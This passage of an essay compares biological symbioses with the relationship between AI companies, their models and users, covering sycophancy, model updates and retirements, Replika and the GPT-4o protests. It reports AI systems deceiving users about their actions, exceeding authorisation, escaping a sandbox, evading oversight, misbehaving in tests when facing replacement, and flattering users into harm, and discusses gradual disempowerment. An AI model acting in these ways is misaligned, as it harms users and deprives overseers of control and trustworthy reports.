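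All of this comes from OpenAI, which gives no figures for how much users preferred the new version or how many testers objected. Its promises are easier to check. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This is an improvement, but it still measures satisfaction, and the woman with the bad business plan was satisfied for most of a year. The later account went further and promised that deception, unreliability and similar problems could block a release even when user trials looked good.

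### A model that users never met

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October and would have run in ChatGPT and in Codex, the company's coding agent. The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model had become less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what it had done. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was also more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always disclose its actions accurately.

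Users might well have liked this model, because they could easily notice that it kept working at a task for longer. If it also did something unauthorised and left that out of its report, the user might never find out, and users can't punish cheating they can't see. The company found the problem in testing, before any customer could rate the model favourably. In this case, users benefited because the company, rather than the people using the model, controlled copying.

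OpenAI's motives are less clear. The company had promised to let such problems block a release, and it may have been keeping its word. It also had other reasons. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the environment meant to contain it, and that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training in August and moved resources to safety. In September the company disclosed that AI agents had accessed government websites without permission, and it again paused training of its most advanced models, according to Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. It announced the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

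So OpenAI had a lot to lose from a model that exceeded its instructions. The victims would have included governments and other businesses, which can retaliate in ways a single subscriber can't. In the earlier example, OpenAI would have borne much of the $10 million. This fits the argument's conclusion, since the company acted where its interests coincided with its users'. It would have been under much less pressure to act if the model had only flattered lonely people.

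Outsiders can also learn little from one cancelled release about how strict the tests usually are, because they don't see how many models passed despite similar doubts. The cancellation removed only one version in the model family. It did not affect GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, which the company had warned could at times evade human oversight, according to the Milwaukee Sun.

### Can anyone else make companies answer to users?

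Where users can judge the service, it matters less who decides which models are copied, because a company that serves people badly loses them to a rival. This competition probably explains why models have become so good at programming. But competition passes on whatever users reward, including their mistakes. In the 2026 study of Claude conversations, users gave higher ratings to exchanges with more potential to harm them, so a company that competed harder for those ratings would have done more harm.

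Competition also pushes companies to release models early. In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development and stronger safety measures. They may have had several motives, but a company that could slow down without falling behind would have less need to ask its rivals to do the same.

Courts and regulators can change what a company has to lose. If a court made the company in the example compensate its users for their $10 million, the $1 million fix would cost less than the compensation. The company's interests would then match the users' even if few of them cancelled. But someone would have to connect the harm to the model, which nine in ten of those users had failed to do. A regulator with access to the company's records might be more likely to find the connection.

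Governments did intervene in 2026, mostly over security and the most serious risks. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that, before the general release of GPT-5.6, the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to release it in stages, with approval customer by customer. This comes close to direct control over how widely a model spreads. But the administration was worried about security, and a model that is safe for a country can still be bad for the person using it.

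Legislation has given companies more lasting obligations. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Outsiders can hold a company to a published framework. Rules about catastrophic risks would probably not have stopped the April 2025 update, though, because flattery is not a catastrophic risk. OpenAI's own safety checks, which at the time focused on harm by malicious users, had not stopped it either.

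Companies could also sanction each other. OpenAI has proposed voluntary standards with other leading developers, with or without government support, and wants international agreement on when development should slow or stop. Rivals have a reason to watch each other, because each loses if the others ignore a rule it obeys, but they have much less reason to object to a profitable flaw they all share.

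The remaining objection is that companies don't control the copying of every model. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't recall them. Someone who downloads the weights decides whether to run their copy of the model, and also suffers if its answers are bad. This puts the user back in the pea plant's position. In this respect, a closed model is like hybrid maize, while a downloadable one is more like a traditional variety, whose seed farmers can save and replant.

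However, few people have the hardware or the skill to run a large model themselves. Most would use a downloadable model through a company that runs it for them, so they would still be customers, though with more suppliers to choose from. The strongest models are still closed, and the best downloadable ones are some months behind, so taking control can mean accepting a less capable model. Farmers who save seed can improve a variety by replanting the best of it, but copies of a model are identical, so a user who wants a better one has to retrain it or wait for someone else to.

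A company that makes its weights downloadable also loses the ability to correct users' mistakes. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o for everyone within about a day. If it had published the weights, anyone who enjoyed the flattery could have kept using that version for as long as they had a computer to run it on.

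## What happens when one partner can be rewritten overnight?

A company that keeps a model's weights private can change the model for all its users within a day. Biological partners sometimes change suddenly too, and a few of these changes are fairly similar to an AI update.

### Sudden change in nature

Reef-building corals live largely on food from algae in their tissues. In very warm water they lose the algae and turn white, which is called bleaching, and many then die. *A community change in the algal endosymbionts of a scleractinian coral* describes a natural bleaching event in the coral *Acropora millepora*. Before the event, most colonies housed mainly type C2 algae, but afterwards type D was the most common. The shift came partly from colonies that survived and changed their main alga (42 per cent) and partly from deaths among colonies with the more sensitive C2 (37 per cent).

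All 14 colonies that had carried a little type D beforehand survived and changed to it. This was probably shuffling, in which a type of algae that was rare in a coral becomes common, rather than the uptake of new algae from the sea. *Biogeographical Patterns of Coral‐Associated Symbiodiniaceae Across Thermal Regimes* cites evidence that the change to type D raised this species' heat tolerance by 1.0 to 1.5 °C, although corals with such algae may grow more slowly. Huang, Carballo-Bolaños and colleagues (2020), in *Leptoria phrygia in Southern Taiwan shuffles and switches symbionts*, moved five colonies of another coral between sites with different temperatures and saw two of them shuffle their algae within 12 months. However, *Rapid Evolution in a Coral Population Following a Mass Mortality Event* found no evidence that shuffling helped a population that also carried heat-tolerant algae.

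Insects can lose bacteria that their ancestors passed down for millions of years. *Unity Makes Strength* reports that cicadas and their relatives long ago acquired two kinds of inherited bacteria, and that one of the two has disappeared many times. In most cases a healthier partner replaced it, often from a group of bacteria that includes insect pathogens. A small change in an existing partner can also matter a great deal. *Aphid Thermal Tolerance Is Governed by a Point Mutation in Bacterial Symbionts* reports that a single mutation in the inherited bacterium *Buchnera* governs how well aphids tolerate heat.

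The most abrupt case began when researchers introduced a legume and its bacterial partner to a New Zealand grassland where the plant had never grown. *The Rhizobia-Lotus Symbioses* describes how the partner's symbiosis genes spread into several native species of soil bacteria, turning each into a legume partner in a single step. But bacteria that gain these genes vary widely in how much they help the plant. Some fix little or no nitrogen, according to *Population genomics of Australian indigenous Mesorhizobium reveals diverse nonsymbiotic genospecies*. One likely reason is that many other genes also affect the partnership, and *Experimental Evolution of Legume Symbionts* notes that most of these differ from one bacterial lineage to another.

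Sudden change also happens in nature, but it happens in one colony, one lineage or one cell at a time, and nobody decides on it. A company can deliberately change every copy of a model on the same night. If it has kept the old weights, it can also reverse the change. After the change, users still have the habits, instructions and feelings they developed with the old version.

### Why it matters that every copy changes at once

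Partner choice and sanctions work only if partners differ. If all of a pea plant's bacteria became mediocre overnight, the plant would have no better strain to favour. The selection term in Price's equation is likewise zero if every individual has the same amount of a trait, however harmful the trait is.

After an update, chatbot users can still switch to another company, but they can't go back to the old version. They also lose a way of finding out what changed. Suppose a model starts to give slightly worse advice about medicines. If half its users still had the old version, a researcher could compare the two groups. Without that group, users can compare the new version only with their memory of the old one, or with another company's model that differs in many other ways.

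Simultaneous change also makes a partner's past conduct weaker evidence. A large fish that returns to the same cleaner fish can learn from earlier visits because it is dealing with the same animal. Suppose a nurse has checked 300 of a chatbot's answers about drug doses and found them all correct. If the chatbot got more than 1 per cent of such answers wrong, there would be less than a 5 per cent chance of a run like that. If the company then replaces the model and the new one gives ten correct answers, the nurse can rule out only error rates above about 26 per cent by the same reasoning. The old record is still some evidence, since the same company probably used similar data and methods, but the nurse can't tell how much.

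Users may not know when a model has changed. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) covers only the first 48 hours of reactions to GPT-5 because OpenAI often adjusted the model without public documentation, and outsiders couldn't tell which version they were using. The model can also change in the middle of a conversation. In September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service might switch models when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, regardless of which model the user had picked (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*).

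### What an update did to Replika's users

Replika is an app that offers an artificial friend or partner. On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka, which makes the app, tightened its age checks and removed erotic role play for users everywhere. Companions that had gone along with sexual messages now replied "let's change the subject".

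*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in the weeks before and after the update. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. People were posting four times as much overall, so the proportions are more informative. The negative share rose by 11 percentage points, whereas in the same weeks of 2022 it had fallen by 1. This difference is very large relative to the usual day-to-day variation (effect size d = 1.84, where 0.8 counts as large). The share of posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 0.13 to 0.65 per cent, and the share mentioning refunds rose from 0.1 to 3.3 per cent.

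Software did most of the sorting, and it made mistakes. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that it had labelled sad and found that 65 clearly expressed sadness, and 40 linked it to the loss of the user's Replika. People who were upset also had more reason to post than people who hadn't noticed a change. The posts are good evidence that the update distressed some users badly, but we can't use them to estimate what proportion of users it harmed.

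The researchers therefore ran an experiment with 320 users of various companion apps. Each imagined an update after which their companion was either the same as before or cold and uninterested in them. Some also read that they could go back to the old version. The table gives their average scores for mourning, out of 100.

| Imagined update | No way back | Old version still available |
|---|---|---|
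| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turned cold | 51 | 39 |

When a companion had turned cold, the option to return to its earlier version reduced users' mourning scores by about 12 points, a small to moderate effect (d = 0.44), but they still mourned more than people whose companion hadn't changed. In that second group, the offer increased mourning, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden change.

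In a second experiment, even improvements could feel like a loss. Mourning averaged 14 among users who imagined no change and 21 among those who imagined a companion that understood language better (d = 0.36). It averaged 40 among those who imagined that the upgraded companion could also love more people at once and was already in love with over 600 others (d = 1.01). The participants only imagined these scenarios, and people often predict their own feelings badly.

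Luka restored the old version on 24 March 2023 for people who had signed up before February. The Reddit data stop at the end of February, so they can't show how much this helped. The experiment suggests that it would have helped somewhat, but that many users would still have felt that something had happened to their companion.

### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from its release on 13 May 2024 until OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. After protests, the company restored it within days, but only for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of them had needed more time to move work such as generating creative ideas off GPT-4o, and preferred its warmth and way of talking.

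On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that it had since improved the personality of its newer models, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If ChatGPT had 190 million daily users, as Lopez assumed when estimating the number of spiral personas, 0.1 per cent would be 190,000 people. And if OpenAI included users of the free version in the total, most of the people in that total couldn't have chosen GPT-4o.

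Some business customers kept GPT-4o in custom assistants until 3 April. For everyone else, existing conversations switched to newer models by default, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, so a person could open an old conversation and find a different model continuing it.

GPT-4o has remained available longer to developers, who can use it through OpenAI's API. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese report on the campaign to save the model, gave 23 October 2026 as the end date for GPT-4o's earliest version. OpenAI plans to shut down the last two dated versions of the main model on 14 January 2027.

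### Who protested, and why?

Lai's sample of 1,482 posts covers 6 to 14 August 2025, when GPT-4o first disappeared. About 27 per cent showed attachment to the model as a friend or companion, and about 13 per cent showed reliance on it for work. Some showed both, and about two-thirds showed neither. Lai argues that the forced switch turned private grievances into a protest about users' rights, though the data can show only that complaints about lost choice and language about rights tended to occur together.

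Wu collected a much larger sample, of 61,846 posts in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. About 40 per cent of the posts that were clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Among these, 37 per cent cited trust or a relationship, 31 per cent the model's style or the quality of its answers, 29 per cent users' rights and 28 per cent the lack of an equal replacement. Among posts with a specific demand, 46 per cent asked OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, and 42 per cent asked for access to the model.

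Neither sample shows how ChatGPT users in general felt, because both researchers searched for the campaign's hashtag, #keep4o, and so mostly missed people who didn't care or who preferred GPT-5. The smaller sample came from only 381 accounts and the larger from 6,270, with an average of about ten posts each, so a few very active people could have strongly influenced the percentages. Lai's sample contained only English posts. This may matter, because Naito found attachment in 78 per cent of Japanese posts and 38 per cent of English ones, though from just 150 posts in all.

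The larger study also used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to classify the posts. Wu has so far checked only the coding of reasons, on 200 posts with one human coder, and agreement was reasonable for the main categories. Wu has not yet checked the figures on demands in the same way.

### Had the newer models become colder?

Many campaigners wrote that GPT-4o's successors had lost its empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this by sending the same scripted messages to GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. The messages came from 14 emotionally difficult conversations, such as one with a grieving person and one with a lonely retiree. They ran each conversation five times per model, and an automated judge scored the 2,100 replies.

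Average empathy scores ranged only from 8.7 to 8.8 out of 10, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Crisis detection scores rose from 8.4 for GPT-4o to 9.2 for GPT-5-mini, but advice safety scores fell from 9.7 to 9.3 because the newer model more often gave advice on matters better left to a professional.

The averages don't show the most worrying result. In one conversation, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm was in acute distress. GPT-4o's score for detecting the crisis fell to 3.6 in the early messages, and in two of the five runs the model missed the crisis at that stage. GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8.

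The test doesn't show that the campaigners imagined the difference. The scores were so close to the top of the scale that they may not have separated warm replies from merely polite ones. The test also runs on software from the first author's company, and nobody has yet compared its scores with those of human clinicians. GPT-5-mini is a small model, and most paying users moved to a different one. OpenAI never released a fixed copy of the later GPT-4o that people used in ChatGPT, so the test may well have used an older version than the one they missed. Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o's less consistent replies included some unusually moving ones that people remembered. This could explain the complaints, but they didn't test it on users.

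### The case for changing everything at once

The self-harm result is also the best argument for sudden replacement. Suppose 1,000 teenagers a week tell a chatbot about self-harm, and it misses the early signs in two out of five cases. If an update halved the miss rate, the chatbot would catch 200 more cases in the first week. None of those teenagers would have to find a better chatbot, or even know that theirs was bad. This matters because a person in a crisis is poorly placed to judge whether a chatbot has noticed it.

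In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering, restoring the earlier version for all users in about a day. No biological host can replace a bad partner that quickly across a whole population. An aphid with a heat-sensitive *Buchnera* can't exchange it for a better one, and a coral without any tolerant algae may die before it finds some. When a strain of root bacteria fixes too little nitrogen, each plant has to starve its own nodules, and the strain often survives in the soil.

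Attachment can get in the way of such repairs. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports one critic's argument that the campaign for GPT-4o was evidence against the model, since it had pleased people so well that they resisted its retirement. That is probably true of some campaigners. But people would also campaign for a model that was good for them, so we can't tell from a protest which kind of model it was. A real fault doesn't make the loss less painful, either. Luka changed Replika in response to a concern about children, and many of those who grieved were adults.

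A company that can repair every copy of an AI at once can also break every copy at once. It can reduce this risk by releasing updates in stages. Suppose an update seriously harms one user in 10,000. If 100 million people get it at once, it harms 10,000 of them. If 1 per cent get it first, it harms 100, and the company can compare that 1 per cent with people who still have the old version. A staged release therefore temporarily restores the variation between copies that a simultaneous release removes. But it also delays repairs for the other 99 per cent, so it is a bad way to fix a fault that is already hurting people.

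### Ways to keep something constant

The simplest way to make a replacement less disruptive is to announce it early. OpenAI promises developers at least six months' notice for most models and three for specialised versions, but warns that previews may get as little as two weeks. It can shorten these periods for safety reasons. Notice lets developers send the same requests to both models and compare the answers, so they have a record of how the new one performs before anything depends on it. The company gave six months' notice for GPT-5 but only three for the last dated versions of GPT-4o, without explaining the difference.

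People who use ChatGPT directly have had less notice. In August 2025 they lost GPT-4o on the day its successor arrived, and they later got about two weeks' notice of its final retirement. More recent notices have been longer. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Model release notes* gave users 90 days' notice of the retirement of o3, a reasoning model, and 30 days' notice of GPT-4.5's.

Fixed versions give stronger protection until their shutdown date. A developer can choose a dated copy of a model that OpenAI won't alter, so its past behaviour stays good evidence of what it will do. But a fixed version also keeps its faults. The nurse checking drug doses would probably want a fixed version, while someone in danger of self-harm might be safer with a model that the company can correct.

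Companies can also keep the weights of retired models. *Where do old AI models go when they die?* (Caswell, 2026) reports that companies almost never delete a model completely, but few have promised to keep one. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of future models it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included the harm to users attached to a retired model and the safety risk, since some Claude models had misbehaved in fictional tests when they faced replacement. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the commentator thezvi praised Anthropic for going further than other AI labs, but wanted practical ways to keep using the old models.

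Stored weights are no use to a user until someone runs them, and Anthropic says that the cost of offering models to the public rises roughly in line with their number. So far it has made one exception, Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to all paying users of its chatbot, and to developers on request. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* does not promise the same for every later model. Because the company still runs Opus 3 itself, it can withdraw the model if a serious fault turns up.

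Users can also prepare for a change by keeping their instructions and notes outside the chatbot and occasionally using a second company's model. This puts them in a similar position to the corals that moved to type D, which already had some of it. This preparation should work well for a programmer or a translator, but it is unlikely to console a person who misses one particular companion.

Some campaigners want OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights. On 7 October 2026 a supporter called BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI publish the weights of models it no longer develops. 量子位 reports a comparison between this request and asking for a finished dish without the recipe, since OpenAI could keep its training data and methods secret. OpenAI also wouldn't have to keep running the model. The campaigners would then have a partner that no company could rewrite, take away or repair.

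## Do time, dependence or slow change protect a partner?

Anyone who kept GPT-4o's weights would have a partner that never changes, but most people will probably live for decades with AI systems that keep changing. Three ideas from biology seem somewhat reassuring. Many people believe that parasites become less harmful the longer they live with their hosts, and that partners who need each other treat each other well. In some mathematical models of mutualism, the species that evolves more slowly also gets the larger share of the benefits, and between people and AI, that would presumably be people.

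### Do parasites grow milder with time?

For much of the twentieth century, biologists expected parasites to evolve towards harmlessness. They usually credited the idea to the pathologist Theobald Smith, although *Reconciling Pasteur and Darwin to control infectious diseases* notes that his own theory was more complex. A dead host spreads nothing, so a parasite that spares its host has longer to infect others. Kun, Hubai and colleagues (2023), in *Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent?*, express the argument through the number of new infections that one infected host causes:

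R₀ = β / (γ + δ)

Here β is the rate at which the host passes the parasite on, γ is the rate of recovery and δ is the extra death rate from the infection. If a parasite can lower δ without changing β or γ, R₀ rises, and selection should eventually remove the harm altogether.

The best-known test of this idea began as pest control in Australia, which European rabbits had overrun. The myxoma virus causes a mild skin tumour in the tapeti, a South American rabbit, but a deadly disease in European rabbits. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* (Kerr, Liu and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers infected wild rabbits at five Australian sites in 1950. The virus seemed to die out, then reappeared in December and spread across much of the south-east. For decades afterwards, scientists tested samples of the virus on laboratory rabbits, which were the same species as the wild ones but had not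 evolved resistance.

The original strain killed an estimated 99.8 per cent of infected rabbits. According to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*, slightly milder strains had taken over within two years but still killed 90 to 99 per cent. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* gives a range of 60 to 95 per cent for the strains that came to dominate. The virus became milder in Europe too, after someone released a different strain in France.

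The virus stayed harmful because the rates in the formula affect one another. Mosquitoes pick it up from sores on a rabbit's skin, so a rabbit that lives longer infects more mosquitoes. But a rabbit's immune system can clear a very mild strain, which stops the spread just as the rabbit's death would. The table shows this with invented daily rates and a β of 0.2.

| Strain | Recovery rate | Death rate | Days infectious | Share of hosts killed | R₀ |
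|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.10 | 0 | 10 | 0% | 2 |
| Intermediate | 0.02 | 0.03 | 20 | 60% | 4 |
| Severe | 0 | 0.10 | 10 | 100% | 2 |

The intermediate strain spreads best even though it kills most of its hosts. This illustrates the trade-off theory, which replaced the older view in the early 1980s after work by the epidemiologists Roy Anderson and Robert May. The theory predicts that a parasite will evolve toward the level of harm at which it spreads best, whether that makes it milder or more harmful.

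The level of virulence that best suits a virus can also change. *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain* explains that Australian rabbits evolved resistance to myxoma virus, which probably favoured more aggressive strains. The virus became milder at first, but by the 1990s some Australian strains caused the immune system to collapse and killed laboratory rabbits faster than the virus of 1950 had.

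Other diseases show no single trend. Kun and colleagues report that HIV became less virulent in Uganda, stayed the same in Switzerland and became more virulent in Italy, the United States and the Netherlands. Smallpox grew deadlier over the centuries. The trade-off theory is well known but has limited support. A review of the link between virulence and transmission found only nine suitable studies and no statistically significant result.

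Old partnerships also seem gentle partly because we can observe only the ones that lasted. Kerr and colleagues suspect that many infections of new host species die out, sometimes because they are too deadly. The 32 beneficial bacterial symbionts that seem to have begun as parasites are also a selective sample. The researchers chose them because they were beneficial, so they show that parasites can become helpful but not how often this happens.

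For AI, protection depends on whether harming users reduces the number of copies. A model can go through several versions in a year, so it has time to evolve. But harm often comes too late to affect its spread. Kun and colleagues point out that death from COVID-19 doesn't shorten the period in which a patient infects others, so killing patients does little to reduce the virus's spread. Similarly, the woman whose chatbot praised her business plan paid for her subscription for most of a year before she lost her savings.

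Harming a host can also stop being a disadvantage when something keeps the host available. Chickens vaccinated against Marek's disease, a viral infection, survive strains that would otherwise kill them, but they still spread the virus. Deadlier strains therefore lost their main disadvantage, which was killing hosts before spreading widely, and the virus became more dangerous to unvaccinated birds. An employee who has to use a chatbot their employer bought is in a slightly similar position, because they keep using it even if it serves them badly. Unlike the vaccine, however, the employer's requirement doesn't protect them from harm.

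When the same trait attracts users and harms them, we should expect a moderate form of it to last, like the intermediate strain. Extreme flattery led OpenAI to withdraw its April 2025 update within days. A model that flatters a little less may please its users without drawing complaints, and could stay in use much longer. One withdrawal is weak evidence for this, but it doesn't support the idea that flattery will fade on its own.

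### Butler's kindly machines

In 1863, a Christchurch newspaper published *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand. He predicted that machines would become the dominant form of life, and that people would be to them what horses and dogs are to us. But he thought it reasonable to suppose that "the machines will treat us kindly", because they would need us to make, feed and repair them. He argued by analogy that people need farm animals and on the whole treat them well.

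The letter is partly satire, and Butler can't have found the argument very comforting, since he ended by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine. His comparison with farm animals is also a poor choice. Farmers need meat chickens and keep billions of them, but breeding for fast growth gave many of the birds weak legs and strained hearts. If I need something from you, I have a reason to keep you able to provide it, but I may have no reason to care about the rest of your life.

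A partner can also stop being needed. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses could still pull ploughs as well as before, but tractors and trucks had improved. Butler thought this could not happen to people because they would always control the reproduction of machines. If machines came to run the mines, chip factories and power stations, his reason for expecting kindness from them would disappear.

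### Captives and conflicts inside cells

In *Endosymbiosis: The feeling is not mutual* (2017), the biologists Patrick Keeling and John McCutcheon questioned whether microbes that live inside other cells are partners. Many look more like captives. They often lose genes that they would need outside, so they can't live without their hosts. This dependence doesn't mean that they are better off than their free-living ancestors.

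The algae in corals fit this description fairly well. Sørensen and colleagues report that the algae double every 3 days when living freely but only every 70 to 100 days inside a coral. The algae give the coral about 95 per cent of the sugars and other products of their photosynthesis, while the coral keeps them short of nitrogen. The coral clearly has most of the control, but the slower growth doesn't necessarily mean the algae are worse off, because free-living algae may also die much more often, and a population that divides slowly in a safe place can still do well.

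A host can even create the need that keeps its partner there. Sørensen and colleagues describe a model by Richard Law and Ulf Dieckmann in which a host captures members of another species. Those still free spend resources defending themselves against capture, so they may reproduce more slowly than the captives. Living inside the host is then better than living outside it, although the captured species would do best if the host didn't exist. People can come to need AI in a similar way. A translator who enjoyed working without AI may have to use it once competitors use it to work twice as fast. The translator is then better off using AI, but might prefer that nobody had it.

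Conflict can persist even when two partners cannot live without each other. Mitochondria have lived inside other cells for well over a billion years. In most plants they pass to the next generation through seeds but not through pollen, so a mitochondrial gene that stops a plant from making pollen does the mitochondria no harm, and it benefits them if the plant makes more seeds instead. Such genes have evolved many times. Genes in the cell nucleus, which do travel in pollen, have often evolved to restore pollen production. The pollenless trait that made American maize vulnerable to disease in 1970 came from such a mitochondrial gene.

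Mitochondria that killed their plants would die with them, so mutual dependence limits how far such conflicts can go. It protects the plant's survival, but it doesn't give the two sides the same evolutionary interests.

### When only one side needs the other

Dependence is often one-sided. In some strains of *Paramecium*, the pond organism that houses green algae, the host needs its algae but the algae can live alone. In other strains, both partners can live alone or neither can. A partner that can live alone has less to lose if the relationship ends, which usually gives it more control over the terms.

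AI companies and their users depend on each other unequally. A company needs users as a group, but losing one user barely affects it. A user who has built a business around one model may lose months of work if the company withdraws it. AI as a whole depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, which gives some protection to the people who provide them, but not to a retired person who only chats with the model.

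In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues apply this reasoning to whole societies. Governments need people as taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need them as workers and customers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need is partly why these institutions serve people as well as they do. If AI systems take over more of the work, institutions could gradually stop responding to people, even if no AI rebels and nobody intends it. People would also lose the means to object, because strikes only work if employers need the strikers.

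Suppose a city gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on its residents' wages. If a tenth of the residents leave because the schools are bad, revenue falls by about 8 per cent. If data centres come to provide 90 per cent of the revenue, the same departures reduce it by only 1 per cent. The mayor might still improve the schools, but no longer has much financial reason to.

States that live on oil money provide some evidence that being needed protects people. Many of them tax their citizens lightly and are not very accountable to them, although political scientists disagree about how much of this is due to the oil. Norway, which already had strong institutions when it found oil, remained democratic. People also look after others they don't need, such as small children and the very old. So need isn't the only reason people are treated well, and voting rights or ownership of the data centres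 could protect people whose work no longer matters. But laws and property rights last only while someone enforces them, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI would influence the courts, the police and public opinion too.

The protection Butler relied on therefore exists now, but it weakens as AI improves. Similarly, in Lo and Zhao's model of rewards, AI stopped helping once it could repair itself well enough.

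### The Red King

In *The Red King Effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) modelled mutualism and found that the species that evolves more slowly is likely to get more than its share of the benefits. Biologists usually assume that it pays to evolve quickly. They call this the Red Queen effect. The name comes from Lewis Carroll's sequel to *Alice in Wonderland*, where the Red Queen tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can just to stay where she is.

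*Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2013) restates the model using the payoffs below, which show how this works. Each cell lists the slow species' gain first.

| | Fast species is generous | Fast species is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow species is generous** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 2 |
| **Slow species is selfish** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by being selfish whatever the partner does. In this game, a player with a selfish partner does better by being generous, because it gets 1 instead of 0. One species therefore tends to end up generous and the other selfish, and the remaining question is which species takes which role.

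Generosity pays better for one species as long as fewer than two-thirds of the other are generous. Suppose that half of each species is generous at the start. Generous individuals then get an average payoff of 1.25 and selfish ones get 1, so both species become more generous. The fast species is the first to become more than two-thirds generous. From then on selfishness pays better for the slow species, which becomes less generous until it is entirely selfish, while the fast species becomes entirely generous. The slow species ends with a payoff of 2 and the fast one with 1.

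If nine-tenths of each species is generous at the start, the fast species gets the better deal instead. Selfishness is at first the better choice for both, but the generous share of the fast species falls below two-thirds first, which makes generosity the better choice for the slow one. With these payoffs, though, the slow species gets the better deal from more starting mixtures than the fast one does. If it hardly evolves, it does so from about two-thirds of them, compared with half if both species evolve at the same speed.

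In the University of Washington's *In mutually beneficial relationship slowest evolving species gains upper hand* (2002), Bergstrom explained the idea with ants that guard caterpillars in return for a sugary liquid. When some ants leave to look for better food, the caterpillars come under pressure to offer more. If the ants stay, they eventually evolve to accept less. A species that evolves quickly gives in to such pressure sooner. Bergstrom did not expect natural selection to favour slow evolution for this reason, and said much more work was needed to find out how important the effect is in nature.

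*Adaptation and enslavement in endosymbiont-host associations* (Frean and Abraham, 2004) found a more extreme version in a prisoner's dilemma. A slowly evolving host rewards each symbiont according to how much it helps. Suppose full help lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 4. The symbiont then gains by helping if the host returns just over a quarter of full help. Fast-evolving symbionts end up giving full help and gaining almost nothing, while the host gains about 3.75. In simulations with 100 hosts, each housing 25 symbionts, the symbionts' average payoff stayed below a tenth of the hosts'.

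This would be a very good deal for people if they were the hosts and AI systems the symbionts. But it requires people to reward each AI system for its own help. When Frean and Abraham made hosts respond to the average help from all their symbionts, both sides soon stopped helping. They also assumed that symbionts couldn't leave, and expected that hosts would have to offer more if symbionts could, as employers do when workers can easily find another job.

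### When the faster partner wins

In later models, the Red King effect depends on details that are hard to measure. Gokhale and Traulsen let individuals interact in groups and assumed that one generous member is enough to produce the whole benefit. In groups of 20, generosity is the better strategy only when fewer than about 6 per cent of the other species are generous, compared with two-thirds in pairs. Both species usually start above that lower threshold, and the one that becomes selfish first wins. A species that evolved eight times more slowly than its partner was better off in pairs but worse off in groups of 20.

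The result also depends on how much each side gets when both are generous. Veller, Hayward and colleagues point out in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (2017) that the original effect reverses if that payoff is below 1. If it were 0.5 instead of 1.5, the threshold in the table would fall to 40 per cent, and the faster species would win more often. The payoff could be this low when both partners do the same job and leave another undone.

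Even then, the advantage may not last. Rare mutations can move a pair of species from one outcome to the other, so over a very long time the starting point stops mattering. Veller and colleagues found that the short-term results then often disappear or reverse. Longer generations made no difference in the long run. The strength of selection on each species, meaning how much an individual's payoff affected its number of offspring, mattered more.

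*The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects* (Gao, Li and Wang, 2015) describes a model in which adding rewards for cooperation could move the advantage from the fast species to the slow one. The advantage also depended on how many partners each side had. A slow host with many fast symbionts tended to do well, but the symbionts did better when each also had several hosts. People who use several chatbots, each serving millions of people, are closer to the second arrangement, though the model did not include anything like a company.

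We have little direct evidence from nature about which partners benefit from evolving slowly. Rubin and Moreau (2016), in *Comparative genomics reveals convergent rates of evolution in ant–plant mutualisms*, compared the genomes of three ant species that depend on plants with those of four related species that don't, and found that the plant-dependent ants' genomes had evolved faster. This suggests that mutualism doesn't generally favour slow evolution, but it doesn't show whether the ants or the plants benefit more.

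### How much faster can AI adapt?

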